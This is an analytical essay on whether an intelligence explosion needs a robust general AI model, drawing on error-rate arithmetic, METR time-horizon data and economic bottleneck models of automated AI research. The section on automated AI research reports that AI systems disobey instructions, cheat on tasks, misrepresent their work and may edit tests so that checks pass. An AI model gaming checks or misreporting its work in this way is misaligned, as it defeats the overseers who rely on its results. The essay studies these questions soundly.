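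Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The models often misjudged positions or directions in a picture, or miscounted objects, in many cases by one. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions dropped from 97.5 to 55 percent, but on vision questions it dropped only from 70 to 67 percent. In another 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the altered detail in the question.

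These scores exaggerate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a panel had already got wrong. The panel consisted mostly of older models, so the newer ones had a fair chance, but every question still targets a known weakness. The test also provides little evidence about the unreleased models behind the mathematical discoveries. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing one of them as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and it may well be more reliable too.

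People are not fully dependable on these questions either. Individual volunteers, with one try and no tools, correctly answered the original question in 91 percent of the families, which is below the single-try scores of the five best models. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how consistent people are when they answer repeatedly, so a full comparison with the models isn't possible. But people who get one easy question in eleven wrong still design aircraft and run hospitals, largely because they and their colleagues catch most of the mistakes.

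### How errors compound

Small error rates matter more in long projects. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability 0.99, the errors are independent, and one error ruins the whole project. The chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the general formula, (1 − e)ⁿ for an error rate e and n steps, from a lecture by their co-author Yann LeCun, and use it to argue that models that generate text one token at a time are too brittle for long tasks.

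| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

A system that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. On these assumptions, a loop of thousands of steps would require higher reliability than any current model has shown on Kelly and colleagues' questions.

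The formula is correct, but it assumes that nobody ever notices a mistake. Anthropic's model produced 14 million tokens while developing its algorithm. If any wrong token would have ruined the result, the model would have needed an error rate of about one in 20 million for an even chance of success. Much more likely, the model went wrong many times and abandoned those attempts.

The next table shows how a checker changes the calculation for the same system, which is right 99 percent of the time, and the same 100-step project. It assumes that the checker never rejects correct work.

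| Arrangement | Chance of completing 100 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| No checking | 37% |
| The checker catches every error, and the system may try each step twice | 99% |
| The checker catches nine errors in ten, and the system retries until the checker accepts | 90% |
| The checker catches every error and retries are unlimited, but half of the errors recur on every try | 61% |
| The checker catches every error and retries are unlimited, but all of the errors recur on every try | 37% |

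In the second row, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps. The third row shows that even a mediocre checker helps a great deal. The last two rows show the method's limit, which is that trying again is useless if the system makes the same mistake every time. A good checker still has some value then, because the system can detect that it is stuck and look for another route or ask for help.

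Repeated attempts can also make a very unreliable system useful, because the checker picks out the attempts that worked. An approach that works only one time in a hundred has a 99.3 percent chance of working at least once in 500 independent attempts. Much of the mathematics of 2026 seems to have depended on this. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, but that its AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given. It must therefore have worked on more than 3,700. A mathematician with that record would be the most productive in history if they could discard all the failures, but useless to colleagues if they couldn't tell which results were right.

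OpenAI made a similarly large effort on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, which would be a century of work if all of them ran throughout. The checker was Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI published its result already in Lean, whereas Fortnow recalls in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that earlier projects needed teams of volunteers to put a single major proof into that form.

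Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a person has to read what the theorem says, which is far less work than checking the whole proof. Szeider read the statement for the 3-SAT result and found that it correctly expresses the intended theorem, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time.

### Errors that recur

Repeated attempts help less when errors are correlated, meaning that a failure on one attempt makes failure on the next more likely. In Kelly and colleagues' results, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, at least one of four tries would have succeeded practically always, but the actual figure was 97.9 percent. Almost all of its errors were on questions that it got wrong every time.

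Random errors made up a larger share of weaker models' mistakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, scored 69 percent with one try and 84 percent with four. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes failed. As models improve, the random errors may disappear first, leaving mistakes that a model repeats every time it gets the same question.

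Correlated errors can also make a system more reliable over a run of answers. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97.8 percent of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only 70 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92 percent of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions and it was almost perfect on the rest. A system with that pattern can be very dependable on familiar work. Its users can learn where the gaps are and avoid them, although an opponent can also find them, as KataGo's did.

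Switching to another company's model is unlikely to fill the gaps, because models from different companies often fail on the same tasks. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, even though it differed only slightly from three others that they nearly always got right. The models came from three rival companies. *CogGym* (2026), which compares the judgments of models and people on published psychology experiments, found a similar overlap: Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people on the same experiments and to differ from them on the same ones.

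Shared errors do the most harm when one model checks another's work. A second model with the same blind spot as the first will approve its mistake, and a majority vote among several such models raises confidence in the answer without making it more likely to be right. The proof checker Lean doesn't share the blind spots of the model whose proof it checks, and neither does a test that runs a program and compares its output with the correct one. Strategy, politics and much of medicine have no equivalent check, so a system working in those fields has to get answers right without feedback on which ones were wrong.

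The robustness claim is therefore too strong as a general rule but reasonable for such fields. Where reliable checks exist, a system that combines an erratic model with a checker and retries can still be dependable. AI research has steps of both kinds. Running a program is a quick test, but choosing a worthwhile experiment takes research judgment, which has to be tested separately.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

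Premise 1 is also appealing partly because people picture intelligence as a ladder, with narrow AI at the bottom, human-level AI somewhere in the middle and superintelligence at the top. On this picture, an AI must reach human level before it can become superintelligent. If the picture is wrong, a system might become superhuman in most respects without ever having been a well-rounded, human-like intelligence.

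Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the ladder. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while a person scores 50 and 90. With equal weights, the person wins by 70 to 67.5, but if mathematics counts for 60 percent, the machine wins by 73 to 66.

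They call a mind "familiar" to the degree that it thinks as we do and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't, and they expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one field. On this view, a silly mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that we lack it. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has wider ability, because the link between the two may hold for people but need not hold for machines.

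They also borrow a point from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in some areas and well below us in others. Schneider holds that AI need not pass through a stage of performing like a normal human in every area before it becomes superintelligent, so anyone who waits for that stage as a warning sign could be caught off guard. Her view contradicts the version of premise 1 in which a machine with an all-round human profile comes first.

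Kelly and colleagues' results give the view some support. Across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (correlation −0.64). Models almost always got logical deduction right, though people did worst at it, and did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The study selected questions that models had failed, which may have distorted the pattern, but no single scale of difficulty fits both people and models.

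A scale does work for comparing models of similar design with each other, even if it is misleading for comparing them with people. When Kelly and colleagues sorted the questions in the same data into four broad categories, GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all of them, and the weakest model overall came last in three. Models of similar design tend to improve at many things together. This gives the breadth claim some support, because broad training does appear to raise many abilities at once.

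People who expect an intelligence explosion also face a measurement problem. Plotting intelligence against time requires expressing it as a number, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that without a linear ordering, intelligence itself can't grow exponentially. They can avoid this objection by measuring something more definite, such as how much computation a given result requires or how long a research project takes. But then they have to show that rapid improvement on that measure would make a system better at the things people are worried about.

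Goldfeder and colleagues challenge the ladder on different grounds, arguing that even people aren't general. In their view, evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and we think we are general because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of these, so in practice we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

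They also argue that specialized AI systems will outperform general ones. One reason they give is the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every problem. Another is "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a system worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. They cite the protein-folding system AlphaFold and conclude that separate AI systems should fold proteins and do chores such as folding laundry.

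The theorem is weaker support than it may seem, because it concerns an average over all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have a lot of structure in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, and the use of number theory in a geometry problem looks like an example. They also note that some large models direct each query to specialised parts, which makes it hard to say whether such a model is a single general system or a collection of specialised ones.

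Instead of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. To build one, they recommend training on large amounts of unlabelled data to acquire generic knowledge, and using world models for planning. So although they reject generality as a goal, their proposal still relies on a kind of general ability to learn quickly.

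A defender of premise 1 could adopt this version, but it is less reassuring than the original. A system with that foundation would not need to be good at everything before it became superhuman at something. It could master one field at a time in whatever order its developers chose, perhaps starting with AI research. Its pace would then depend on how quickly it could learn each new field.

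## Automated AI research: the abilities that self-improvement needs

Premise 2, that no intelligence explosion can start before a robust general model exists, is true only if some necessary part of AI research requires such a model. One way to find out is to go through the tasks AI researchers do and ask which abilities each one requires.

### Research without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler makes the most direct case against premise 2 in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote before language models could produce useful programs. He accepts Good's idea that machines could design better machines, but rejects the usual picture of how this would happen, in which a single agent acts in the world and rewrites itself.

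Drexler points out that AI research and development (R&D) consists of many different technical tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests), searching for better network designs and designing chips. He calls these tasks loosely coupled and adds that "none requires universal competence". AI tools can therefore take them over one at a time, and better tools speed up the work that produces the next tools.

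Suppose one program proposes network designs, another writes fast code for the chips, and a third prepares training data. None can do another's job. If the first finds a better design, the laboratory can use it to rebuild all three, and the rebuilt programs will find the next improvement sooner. This is recursive self-improvement, even though no program has modified itself.

Drexler argues that building one agent that does everything would be harder than building separate tools, because the agent would need all the tools' abilities and its developers would also have to integrate them tightly and make the whole system act independently. He therefore expects the tools to come first. Automated research might produce a general-purpose agent, but it has no natural role for one as a component. Drexler also warned that people who expect no intelligence explosion until there are self-improving agents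 have become complacent, and this criticism applies almost unchanged to premise 2.

Drexler's own text offers defenders of premise 2 some support. He says a system may need extensive knowledge of the world to do one narrow job well, such as translation. A research tool may likewise need broad training, as the mathematical systems of 2026 apparently did. Drexler denies only that the tool must be competent in every field it knows about.

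He also defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of tools that could build any new tool on request would meet this definition, so a defender might call the whole collection a robust general model. Premise 2 would then hold as worded, but it would not be reassuring, because the collection needs only its tools for AI research to start the loop and can add tools for law and medicine later.

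Drexler was right that automation would come task by task, with people doing the rest, but less right about the tools, since laboratories now use general-purpose language models for much of this work. The tasks may also be less loosely coupled than he thought. Correct code doesn't help if the experiment measures the wrong thing, and researchers often choose their next question because of an odd earlier result. Someone has to keep the parts consistent with one another, and so far people have mostly done this.

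### The threshold of full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define a threshold, ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), that includes this coordinating work. Systems that reach it can handle the whole development cycle without people, from deciding what to investigate and planning experiments to building, testing and improving new AI systems. The definition allows for either one model or many tools working together, so it is compatible with Drexler's picture.

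Eth and Davidson are mainly interested in a software intelligence explosion, driven by improvements in network designs, training methods, data and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory). A system could make all of these improvements without knowing how to run a chip factory or negotiate with an electricity supplier.

ASARA requires a narrower range of abilities than AGI but a higher level of skill. It has to do the work of only one industry, but as well as the people who now push the field forward, whereas an AGI needs only the ability of a capable person. Either threshold could come first. A system could reach ASARA and still be bad at tax law or at counting coffee mugs in a picture. A system could also do most office jobs as well as a capable person without reaching ASARA, because most capable people couldn't run the research at a leading AI laboratory.

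Progress would probably speed up before ASARA, since each newly automated task saves some time. ASARA is the threshold at which the loop could continue without people. How much the remaining human tasks slow progress before then is a separate question.

### Which steps a computer can check

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They count programming as part of designing experiments. This section separates programming from design and adds the decision about what to try on a large scale.

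A researcher might suspect that a language model learns faster if it is trained on easy texts before hard ones. The table shows this example at each of the six steps.

| Step | In the example | Can a computer quickly check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Pick this idea over a hundred others | No. The value of the choice becomes clear only after the project, if at all |
| Designing an experiment | Train two small models on the same texts, one from easy to hard and one in random order | Partly. A program can confirm that both models read the same texts, but not that the comparison answers the question |
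| Writing code | Write the program that sorts the texts and trains the models | Mostly. Tests show whether the program works |
| Running it | Start both runs and watch for crashes or unstable training | Mostly. A crash is obvious, but the right response to a struggling run may not be |
| Interpreting results | Decide whether the order helped, or whether the sorting program had also removed duplicate texts | Partly. A repeat shows whether the difference is real, but someone has to think of the duplicates |
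| Deciding what to scale | Decide whether to use the method in a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars | No. The answer comes late, and nobody learns what the money would have achieved elsewhere |

Writing and running code are largely verifiable, and design and interpretation have verifiable parts. The choices at the beginning and end of a research project depend on judgment about which questions, measurements and results deserve attention.

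Companies have automated the work roughly in this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), by September the company had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to enlarge, halt or release a system. This division doesn't prove that the models can't make those decisions, because a company may reserve them for its staff when mistakes would be expensive or dangerous.

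The pattern has exceptions. In November OpenAI published further measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. A computer can measure whether inference code is correct and fast, so these tasks would be among the easier ones to automate if checking were all that mattered. A quick check lets a system practise and try again, but it doesn't make the problem easy.

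A fast check can also partly replace judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory can run 1,000 small experiments a month. If an excellent researcher chooses the ideas and 5 percent of them work, the laboratory gets 50 improvements. A system with poor judgment, whose ideas work only 1 percent of the time, would still produce ten, so the loop would continue less efficiently. The laboratory can't try a hundred versions of its largest models and keep the best, because a single training run may take three months or more. For those models, it needs either good judgment or small experiments that reliably predict results at large scale.

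### Why AI research might come early

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that companies may well automate AI research before most other work. They give four reasons. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. AI companies also have better data and more expertise on their own work than on anyone else's.

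Companies will try to automate AI research because it would give them an advantage over competitors, but that doesn't show they will succeed. The other reasons concern whether they can. An AI agent can change a training method, observe the result and learn which changes help, while an agent working in biology may have to wait for cells to grow.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also collect evidence that AI already does some of this research well. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved. AI systems working on their own have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. In some situations, they predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed or which next steps are worth taking. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning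 conference. This shows that a system can link all the steps together, but because workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, it doesn't show that the system does them as well as a leading researcher.

Their list of weaknesses is just as relevant to premise 2. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. They also can't complete some tasks. GPT-6, for example, fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Systems that do well on benchmarks may also not make real work faster. One study they cite found that software maintainers would reject many program changes that pass the tests of a standard coding benchmark.

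Cheating is a particular problem for an automated loop. The earlier retry calculations assumed that a checker catches most errors and that the system makes them only by accident. A system that looks for ways to satisfy the checker will find the errors that the checker misses. If it can edit the test, it may pass without writing a working program. A laboratory using such a system needs a checker that it can't tamper with or mislead, and one may not exist for questions such as "is this experiment worth doing?"

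Even a system that does only AI research therefore needs to be somewhat dependable, but only within that field. A system that never cheats on a training experiment might still give terrible legal advice, so the weaknesses on the list don't show that the loop needs a robust general model.

### METR's measurements

The most relevant tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person one hour. The hour measures the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

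In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the design. Models attempt a large set of tasks that people have also done, and METR rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgment.

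Progress on the time-horizon measure is still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this continued, the horizon would grow from one week to half a year in 4.7 doublings, or about 17 months. That is close to the tentative extrapolation by Chan, Winter and colleagues, in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

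The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours might be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

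Multiplying task length by the same factor also adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for these systems than tasks that take two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of length. A model can therefore extend its time horizon from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress of earlier years came in this easier range, which models with horizons of many hours passed long ago.

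Long tasks are hard to find and expensive to pay people to do. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, it couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. But METR (2026) reports that on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

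The November tests of judgment found similar problems in later models. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is real AI research, since the designer must decide what to measure so that a high score means something. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier such work was "clearly below the bar". The bar was evidently a minimum standard that a design could meet without being something a researcher would want to use.

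In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, according to its summary (2026). Another of the five tasks in that evaluation was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. The two tasks are nearly opposite in how they are judged, since the fastest time wins the speedrun, while the only standard for a good argument is what thoughtful people think of it.

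Results that depend on people's opinions are harder to interpret. The researchers who scored the evaluation designs work for one organisation, and what they find useful may reflect what they are working on. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. The time horizon can therefore show a smooth curve for the verifiable part of AI research, but there are only a few scattered ratings for judgment.

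### Benchmark tasks and a researcher's real tasks

Models also do much worse on the tasks that researchers give them than on METR's tasks. Udinmwen reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The best models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that last a working week, more than ten times as long.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stricter comparison, at a success rate of 80 percent. He used the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about twelve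 minutes.

One objection to the twelve-minute figure, which Naam discusses, is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15 percent of them, a model would have to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. If 20 percent were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach that rate. The horizon at 80 percent may therefore depend as much on how clearly people write their requests as on how capable the models are. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This is difficult to assess, because Anthropic has published less detailed data and redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

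The 46 percent figure is less sensitive to this problem and still shows a large gap. Part of the reason is probably that METR and others need benchmark tasks with a clear description and a result they can score, which excludes much of what makes real work difficult. An employee's request may omit the reason for the task, depend on an old decision that nobody wrote down, or be for the wrong thing. A good human colleague would notice these problems, and noticing them is part of research judgment. It is also close to what people mean by robustness.

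### Is research judgment general or a speciality?

Premise 2 may be right if research judgment is a form of robust generality, because a system would then need something like a robust general model before it could take over the steps that people still control. But if judgment is a speciality that a system can learn from enough examples, premise 2 loses its best support.

One reason to think AI research needs general ability is that research is always partly new. A familiar rule may not apply to the next experiment, and the most important result may be one that nobody thought to measure. Interpreting an experiment also requires working out what caused what, as in the example of the sorted texts and the missing duplicates. Richens and Everitt's theorem connects this causal knowledge with the ability to cope when conditions change. METR's results are also consistent with this view. The models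 fell short both at designing an evaluation and at rating a philosophical argument, which have little subject matter in common, as they would if they lacked some general ability that both tasks need.

But both tasks also have answers that no computer can check, which makes it hard to train a model on either task. The models may lack two separate skills for this same reason, in which case they need training in each skill rather than a general ability that covers both.

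One argument that research judgment is a speciality is that a model could learn it from the records laboratories keep. A large AI company has data on thousands of experiments, including what its researchers expected and what happened. A model can learn from these which ideas tend to work, much as a Go engine learns which positions tend to win. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an early experiment by Wen and others in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Evaluation designs also went from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar in a year, which suggests that judgment isn't out of reach of current methods. Human judgment seems fairly specialised too, since a brilliant chemist may not know which questions in economics are worth asking.

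The weakness of this case is that choosing between two finished proposals is much easier than thinking of a good one. Someone has already stated the question, excluded the hopeless options and picked the benchmark for comparing the rest. In effect, the experiment turned a small part of judgment into a verifiable task. Companies may be able to turn more and more of judgment into such tasks, but the records they train models on contain only the ideas that people had and chose to test.

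An experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would train a model on a laboratory's records up to a certain date, then test its judgment on later decisions in familiar kinds of AI research, on decisions made after a major change of method (such as the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer), and on decisions in an unrelated field, such as the design of clinical trials. The outcomes of these decisions would have to be known to the researchers but absent from the model's training data.

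| Familiar AI research | After a change of method | Unrelated fields | What it would mean for premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert level | Expert level | Poor | Judgment is a speciality, and the loop needs no robust general model |
| Expert level | Poor | Poor | Judgment is a speciality that goes out of date, so the loop could start but might stall |
| Poor, unless the model also does well elsewhere | Poor, unless the model also does well elsewhere | Improves together with AI research | Judgment is general, and premise 2 is largely right |

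The last row is about whether the abilities rise together, so it requires comparing several models. Researchers would have to vary how much the models practice AI research while keeping their broad training the same. Comparing successive releases wouldn't be enough, because new models usually have both broader training and more of this practice, so they might improve at all the abilities for two unrelated reasons.

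The result after a change of method would be especially informative, because an intelligence explosion would probably change the methods of AI research several times. Each time, a system whose judgment was good only for the old methods would have to gather new records by running experiments that it was bad at choosing.

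## Partial automation: how the tasks left to people limit the speed

Suppose research judgment requires robust general ability, so that AI takes over most of AI research but leaves some decisions to people. Premise 2 implies that an intelligence explosion can't start in that situation. Whether this is true depends on how much a small amount of human work can slow down the rest of the research.

### A fixed share of the work

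Imagine a research project that takes one person 100 days. AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work k times as fast, and the person still needs ten days for the rest. The project now takes 10 + 90/k days. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work k times, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.9, the project goes 5.3 times as fast if k is 10, 9.2 times if k is 100 and 9.9 times if k is 1,000. However large k is, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, because the ten days of human work remain. With s = 0.99 the limit is 100 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program.

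Generality and robustness affect different parts of the formula. A system with gaps in its abilities leaves more work to people, which lowers s. An unreliable system needs someone to check its work, which lowers k. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, k can't exceed 10, even if the AI finishes instantly. A system that could attempt 99 percent of the work but needed this much checking would speed up the project only 9.2 times, slightly less than a fully dependable system that could do only 90 percent.

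A tenfold speed-up fits five years of research into six months, which is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion. By this arithmetic, a system that left a tenth of the work to people could speed up research almost tenfold, if nothing else slowed it down.

However, the formula is more likely to overstate the speedup for a company than for one person. Suppose 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers spend all their time choosing experiments, and the other 900 carry them out. If AI takes over the work of the 900, the laboratory can run ten times as many well-chosen experiments only if the 900 can learn to choose them too. If none of them can, the original 100 still take as long to make each choice, so the laboratory runs no more well-chosen experiments than before.

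### When cheap work can replace scarce work

The formula also assumes that every project needs the same ten days of human work, however cheap the rest becomes. But researchers can often substitute one kind of work for another. A researcher who would spend a week choosing which idea to test when experiments are expensive can instead try twenty ideas, with much less deliberation, once AI can write the code and run small tests for almost nothing. Other tasks can't be replaced this way. For example, a company still has to decide what to include in its next large training run, however much code it writes.

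The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At σ = 0, every task is a strict bottleneck and the formula above applies. Between 0 and 1, extra automated work partly makes up for scarce human work, but total output still has a limit. At σ = 1, the limit disappears, and each doubling of automated work raises total output by the same percentage. Above 1, automated work can replace human work entirely.

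Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the limit for values of σ below 1. If AI does a share s of the work and the supply of AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise by at most

(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

With 90 percent of the work automated, the maximum speedup is 10 times at σ = 0, 100 times at σ = 0.5 and about 370 times at σ = 0.61. Nobody has measured σ for people and AI systems doing research. Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of automation across the whole economy, and similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. Current evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether the remaining 10 percent of human work would be a severe constraint or a mild one.

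Economists who expect only a gradual speedup in growth from AI usually assume that σ is well below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the slowest tasks "weak links", because even an infinite amount of everything else can't raise output beyond what these tasks allow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

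To test the idea on American history, Jones and Tonetti estimated how productivity in private business would have grown if machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. They found that about 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, because improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little when the tasks left to people limit output.

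Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If AI continues the past pattern of automation across the whole private economy, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in the model, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links. These dates are rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. The simulations also cover the whole economy, which includes a great deal of physical work, while AI research is almost entirely digital.

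The historical result supports both sides, because it shows that people gain little from better machines while the set of automated tasks stays fixed, but gain a lot when it grows. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some dangers sooner, since damage to one link can break a whole chain. For example, a system that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system. Slow growth alone is therefore not a reason to expect less harm.

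### A model in which the share grows

The fixed-share formula describes a single moment. During an intelligence explosion, AI progress would change the share of the work that AI can do, and Tadepalli's model includes this feedback. It holds the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed, so any acceleration has to come from better software.

Better software improves both AI's capability and its efficiency. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, so higher efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers. When AI gets better at a task that is already automated, Tadepalli counts that as a gain in efficiency, although most people would call it a gain in capability.

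| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of AI technology |
| R | Research output |
| L | The number of human researchers (fixed) |
| Z | The hardware available for running AI researchers (fixed) |
| α | Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do; the share left to people is 1 − α = A^(−μ) |
| μ | The percentage by which the share left to people shrinks when A rises by 1 percent |
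| ν | Efficiency, equal to cA^η, where c is a constant |
| η | The percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1 percent |
| X | AI labour, equal to νZ and measured in human researchers |
| σ | How easily one task can replace another, between 0 and 1 |
| λ | How well parallel research adds up: 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work, less if they do |
| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises |
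| δ | A constant that sets the overall pace |

Technology grows at the rate δR^λ / A^β. More research speeds it up, and the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it down. Research output depends on how the laboratory divides people and AI labour among the tasks. If it divides them as well as possible, and people do only the tasks that AI can't,

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

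Once α exceeds X/(L + X), AI labour is spread so thinly that people go back to helping with automated tasks, and output is L + X. At σ = 0.5, the long formula reduces to R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L). The table uses σ = 0.5 and shows research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
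|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

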